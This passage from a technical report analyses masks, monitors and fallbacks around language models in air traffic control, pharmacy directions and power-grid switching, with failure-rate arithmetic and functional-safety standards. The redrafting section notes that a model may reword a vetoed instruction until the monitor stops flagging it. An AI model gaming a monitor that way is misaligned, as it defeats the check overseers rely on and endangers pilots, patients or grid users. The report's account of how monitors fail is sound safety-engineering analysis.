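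| Mask and monitor | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 0.53% |
| Monitor misses everything | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Mask and monitor both ineffective | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1% | 50.5% |

Even with a monitor that misses only one unsafe draft in ten, 9.3 per cent of issued instructions are unsafe if enough of the drafts are unsafe. Adding the mask reduces that share to about a seventeenth. It also reduces delay, because the program needs an average of 1.07 drafts per instruction instead of 1.85.

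These figures are based on m staying at 0.1 when the mask lowers p, which may be too favourable. The monitor might catch every draft that breaks a formal rule and miss every draft that is legal but wrong. If nine in ten unsafe drafts broke a rule, m would be 0.1 without the mask. The mask would then remove the unsafe drafts that the monitor would have caught, leaving p at 0.05 and m at 1. The unsafe share would be 5.1 per cent instead of 0.53 per cent. Designers therefore have to measure m on drafts written under the mask.

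The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent, with the same p, m and f each time. But every redraft starts from the same request and much the same information, so a model that misunderstands the pilot once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, every draft is unsafe in one situation out of 20 and no draft is unsafe in the other 19, so the average p is still 0.05. If the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of missing each unsafe draft, unlimited redrafting eventually issues an unsafe instruction in every bad situation, or 5 per cent of the time. A limit of three drafts reduces this to about 1.4 per cent and sends the remaining bad situations to another fallback.

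At temperature zero, the model repeats its draft exactly unless the program changes the prompt or the mask. Including the monitor's reason for rejecting the draft in the prompt can help, as can a penalty like the one in Agent-C. But the model may then reword the instruction until the monitor no longer flags it, in which case m rises with each attempt.

### When both layers rely on the same false fact

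Suppose the monitor has no radar of its own and uses the position feed that has lost B2. It passes every clearance for runway 22, so m = 1. The mask uses the same feed, so its rules about the runway also stop working, p returns to 0.5, and about half of the issued instructions are unsafe. Even if p stayed at 0.05, the unsafe share would be 5.1 per cent, slightly higher than with no monitor, because the false vetoes remove a few safe drafts.

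If the feed is wrong for even 1 in 100 clearances and both layers work normally the rest of the time, the overall unsafe share rises from 0.53 per cent to about 1.0 per cent. A better language model for the monitor or a faster mask would not reduce this increase.

Engineers call a fault that disables several safeguards together a common-cause failure, and they often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, and a share β of those failures has a cause that disables both, then:

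P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and no common causes, both fail once in 10,000 cases. Setting β = 0.1 raises that to about once in 925, nearly eleven times as often. Almost all of these joint failures come from the βq term, so eliminating every independent fault would barely reduce the rate. The model suits duplicated hardware better than a mask and a monitor, which differ in design and in how often they fail. It still shows why multiplying two failure rates is misleading.

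Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separate development is enough to prevent shared failures. It examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to a summary by the engineering writer Jack Ganssle, who quotes the paper's conclusion that a model assuming independent errors "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), describes the versions as individually extremely reliable, yet several of them failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

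Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on a random half of the hardest 2 per cent of inputs and never on the rest. Each then fails on 1 per cent of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on 0.01 per cent of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as many. Hard cases for air traffic software might include an aircraft straddling the runway edge or two aircraft with similar call signs.

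*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews the later work. Bishop traced many shared faults to ambiguities and omissions in the specification. Littlewood and Miller argued that teams can improve reliability by deliberately using different development methods, and Hatton found that several versions may still be useful even when their failures are not independent. So a second encoding of the rules is worth having, but its designers should not claim the reliability they would get if the two encodings failed independently.

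For runway 22, independence would require at least three things:

- Separate sensors. The checker could use the positions that aircraft broadcast and the monitor a ground radar.
- Separate rule encodings. The monitor's authors should work from ICAO's text rather than from the mask's formulas, or they will copy the mistake about "occupied".
- Separate teams, with different tools where possible, because a fault in a shared parser or call-sign database would reach both programs.

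Both teams would still read the same Doc 4444, and both could misread an ambiguous sentence in it. Separate encodings can also contradict each other. If the mask permits only instructions that the monitor vetoes, no draft can pass. The teams can test for this by checking that every situation has at least one instruction, such as "stand by", that both the mask and the monitor allow.

A second language model used as a monitor may not make errors independently of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. A designer who replaces a weak monitoring model with a stronger one from the drafting model's developer may therefore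 lower m on an average test but keep the errors that matter most, which are the ones both models make.

### What to do after a veto

Besides redrafting, a system can issue a default instruction, stay silent or hand the case to a person. Which of these is safe depends on where A1 is.

| Fallback | A1 is waiting beside runway 22 | A1 is about to land, and B2 is on the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Redraft | Costs a few seconds | May use up the time A1 has left |
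| Default instruction | "Hold position" is safe. | "Hold position" is impossible to obey; "go around" (abandon the landing) would work. |
| Silence | A1 keeps waiting. | A1 lands if it already has a clearance. |
| Handover to a person | The controller has time to look. | The controller may not understand the problem in time. |

Silence is safe only if the situation stays safe without a new instruction until somebody can step in. It is dangerous when an aircraft is already heading into danger, or when an earlier instruction is still in force, as over Überlingen. A program should therefore keep handling the case after a veto. It needs a timer that starts when the pilot calls and triggers another fallback if no instruction has gone out.

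A program can issue a default instruction at once because it doesn't need to wait for the language model. But "go around" can be wrong, for example if another aircraft is crossing the departure path, so the monitor should check the default too. Designers can prepare a different default for each phase of flight. In the test of SafeDec, substituting the same action in every situation led to fewer completed tasks than using a mask.

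*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam et al., 2026) describes a design in which a language model chooses and calls software for power-grid calculations, and a verification gate checks the results against physical and operating limits. If the check fails, the system tries a limited number of repairs. If none works, it reports that it has no valid result. One of the agents, which tries to bring a network back within its limits after a fault, repaired 17 of 39 cases. An engineer planning a network can work on the other 22 later, but an operator in the middle of a fault needs an answer for those cases too.

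Handover to a person can work as a fallback in slower settings. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, had a model translate reports of drug side effects from Japanese into English. A program compared the drug names in the two texts, and in the planned system any mismatch sends the report to a person or to further processing. The check relies on dictionaries and doesn't recognise slightly misspelled names. A delayed report does little harm, but a controller who takes over a clearance has less time and must work out where the aircraft are and what the assistant has already told the pilots. The handover should therefore include the vetoed draft, the rule it broke and the observation that proves the violation.

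### False vetoes and the people who receive them

False vetoes become a larger share of all vetoes as the drafts improve. With m = 0.1, f = 0.02 and p = 0.05, the monitor correctly vetoes 4.5 per cent of drafts and wrongly vetoes 1.9 per cent, so about three vetoes in ten are false. If a better model lowers p to 0.001, about 96 per cent of vetoes are false, and a controller would see around 20 false vetoes and one correct one in 1,000 drafts.

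People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or dismiss them, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If the controller can override the monitor, dismissing correct vetoes raises the effective miss rate. Suppose the controller overrides 30 per cent of correct and false vetoes alike. At p = 0.05, m then rises from 0.1 to 0.37, and the unsafe share of issued instructions rises from 0.53 to about 1.9 per cent. Removing the override would prevent this, but a false veto could then block an urgent instruction.

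Loosening the monitor reduces false vetoes but increases misses. It may be better to reserve the veto for errors that have grave consequences and reliable evidence, such as a clearance for an occupied runway, and to use alerts for the rest. Luvini and colleagues' fast model for live use is better suited to alerts because it gave six false alarms in 14 reports.

### Amazon's system for pharmacy directions

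Amazon Pharmacy deployed a system of this general kind, called MEDIC, for medication directions. Pais, Liu and colleagues describe it in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). A technician retypes the prescriber's note, which often uses abbreviations, as a sentence the patient can follow. A mistake at this step can be fatal, as in the paper's example of typing "daily" for methotrexate, a drug that some patients take once weekly.

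MEDIC suggests the sentence in three stages:

1. A program with pharmacy rules standardises the prescriber's text.
2. A small language model, DistilBERT, marks its components, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. The researchers trained it on 1,000 directions that experts had annotated, plus synthetic examples.
3. Another program assembles the components into a direction and applies five safety checks.

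MEDIC's program stops if a component of the direction conflicts with a medicine database or has several values, if there is a dose but no verb, if the frequency is missing, or if a tablet or capsule has no dose. The technician then writes the direction without a suggestion. MEDIC needs no mask, because the model never writes the text itself. The model can still mark the wrong words, and "once daily" for methotrexate would pass any check that only looks for missing components.

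On 1,200 prescriptions, the researchers counted errors that could have led to a near-miss, an error that a pharmacist catches before the patient receives the medicine. T5, a language model trained on 1.5 million directions, made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. The best Claude model of that period, prompted with ten examples, made 4.38 times as many. But on the roughly 80 per cent of prescriptions for which MEDIC produced a suggestion, T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's advantage over T5 therefore came from making no suggestion in the difficult cases, which T5 answered with misleadingly high confidence.

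When the pharmacy replaced an older system with MEDIC, near-misses related to directions fell by 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 26 to 40 per cent). This was a before-and-after comparison, as Pais and colleagues acknowledge, so other changes may have contributed. The measure also counts only errors that pharmacists caught, so it doesn't measure how many reached patients. All the comparison models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error ratios are weak evidence about current models.

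MEDIC also has a monitor, which extracts the components from the technician's sentence, compares them with those from the prescriber's text and flags any difference. It flagged 95.1 per cent of past errors that pharmacists had sent back. Its performance differed in live use, which the researchers attribute to human behaviour, system limitations and data quality.

This monitor uses the same normalisation and extraction stages as the suggestions. If the model misreads the prescriber's frequency and the technician accepts the suggestion, the monitor may misread the frequency in the same way and find no difference. The 95.1 per cent figure comes from errors that pharmacists had already returned, so it may not reflect this weakness. The pharmacist is the more independent check because they review every direction against the original prescription. That review is more important now that technicians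 accept more suggestions, with acceptance up 28.5 per cent after deployment.

### A grid-switching model with a learned grammar

When wildfire risk is high, a utility may shut off power lines so that they cannot start a fire. Opening a few more lines can redirect the flow of electricity and reduce the number of customers who lose power. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) use a language model to propose these switching actions. The model receives a summary of the shutoff and proposes up to three lines to open.

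Its answers follow a small action grammar, in which `open(S6:135)` means "open line 135 in corridor S6" and `do_nothing` means "open no lines". The paper calls this a constrained grammar but describes no masking during generation. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, learns the format from its prompt and training examples, so it can still write answers that break it. Chehade and Zhu warn that a single draft may be malformed, and they discard malformed plans when preparing the second round of training.

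After a plan is generated, a program enforces the rules by checking that the plan follows the grammar, that the shutoff has not already disconnected the chosen lines, and that the plan stays within the limit of three. The program then uses a simplified model of power flow to calculate whether the network can operate. A full calculation, which also gives the voltages, is optional. The system can generate several plans, discard those that fail and choose the best of the rest.

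A mask could enforce the first three checks, because they depend only on the text, the list of available lines and a count up to three. It could not easily replace the power-flow calculation, which needs a complete plan. The mask would reduce the number of rejected drafts, and the calculation would catch plans that pass the first three checks but that the network cannot carry.

The researchers created 200 shutoff scenarios on a standard test network with 118 connection points and split them between training and testing. The full power-flow calculation found no solution for half of the untrained model's plans. Training reduced this failure rate to below 10%. A simple neural network had the lowest failure rate, although its plans were occasionally much more expensive. The paper doesn't report how often plans were malformed, so it doesn't show how much a mask would have helped.

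If every plan fails, the system does nothing, which the researchers call a safe default. Doing nothing is safe only if the network can tolerate the state the shutoff left it in. If a line is overloaded, it stays overloaded, and the operator needs to know that the system found no valid plan, not that none was needed.

### What functional-safety guidance recommends

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. IEC 61508, its general industrial standard, predates language models. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI which contains guidance but no requirements. A late draft of that report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), covers non-AI functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. It has separate clauses on switching to another controller, supervision within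 safe limits, and redundancy and diversity.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, summarise its three suggested designs:

- A backup without AI takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions.
- A supervisor restricts the AI system to a safe subset of actions.
- Several AI components produce outputs, and a voter combines them.

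A default instruction issued without the language model fits the backup design, and a mask or shield fits the supervisor design. Knight and Leveson's result applies most directly to voting between several language models.

The report also classifies AI systems by how much influence they have on safety. At level D, the AI system is outside the safety function and cannot interfere with it, so engineers can use existing methods to control the risk. Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. It forecasts how a leak will spread and informs the operators, while a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves once the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The two systems use separate logic but the same hydrogen readings, so a stuck sensor could distort the forecast and delay the shutdown.

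An assistant that transmits clearances would fit level D only if some other system kept the aircraft safe without it. Such a system is harder to build than a shutdown valve, because no single action makes every aircraft safe. An assistant that only drafts text for a controller comes closer to fitting level D, if the controller actually checks the drafts.

Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level, from A for the most critical to E. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a monitor and a backup must meet the requirements of the whole function. If the function needs level A, so do they, and current practice could then permit level C for the complex software they protect. This practice is for traditional software, and the paper predicts that extending it to AI will be difficult. Unless the AI component can report its own failures, the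 monitor must relate inputs to outputs well enough to detect an error. A monitor that needs a language model to interpret pilots' speech would have trouble meeting level A.

ISO and IEC are also preparing a technical specification with firmer requirements, TS 22440. Its first part will cover non-AI safety functions that protect systems using AI, and will apply alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. The comment period for the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) still described the specification as a draft that could change when it announced a webinar for 30 June. In October, Flehmig and colleagues listed TS 22440 as under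 development.

The draft of TR 5469 also warns about AI systems that keep changing in use, because their behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. In a combined system, p, m and f therefore hold only for particular versions. A new drafting model can change all three, even if the mask and the monitor stay the same.
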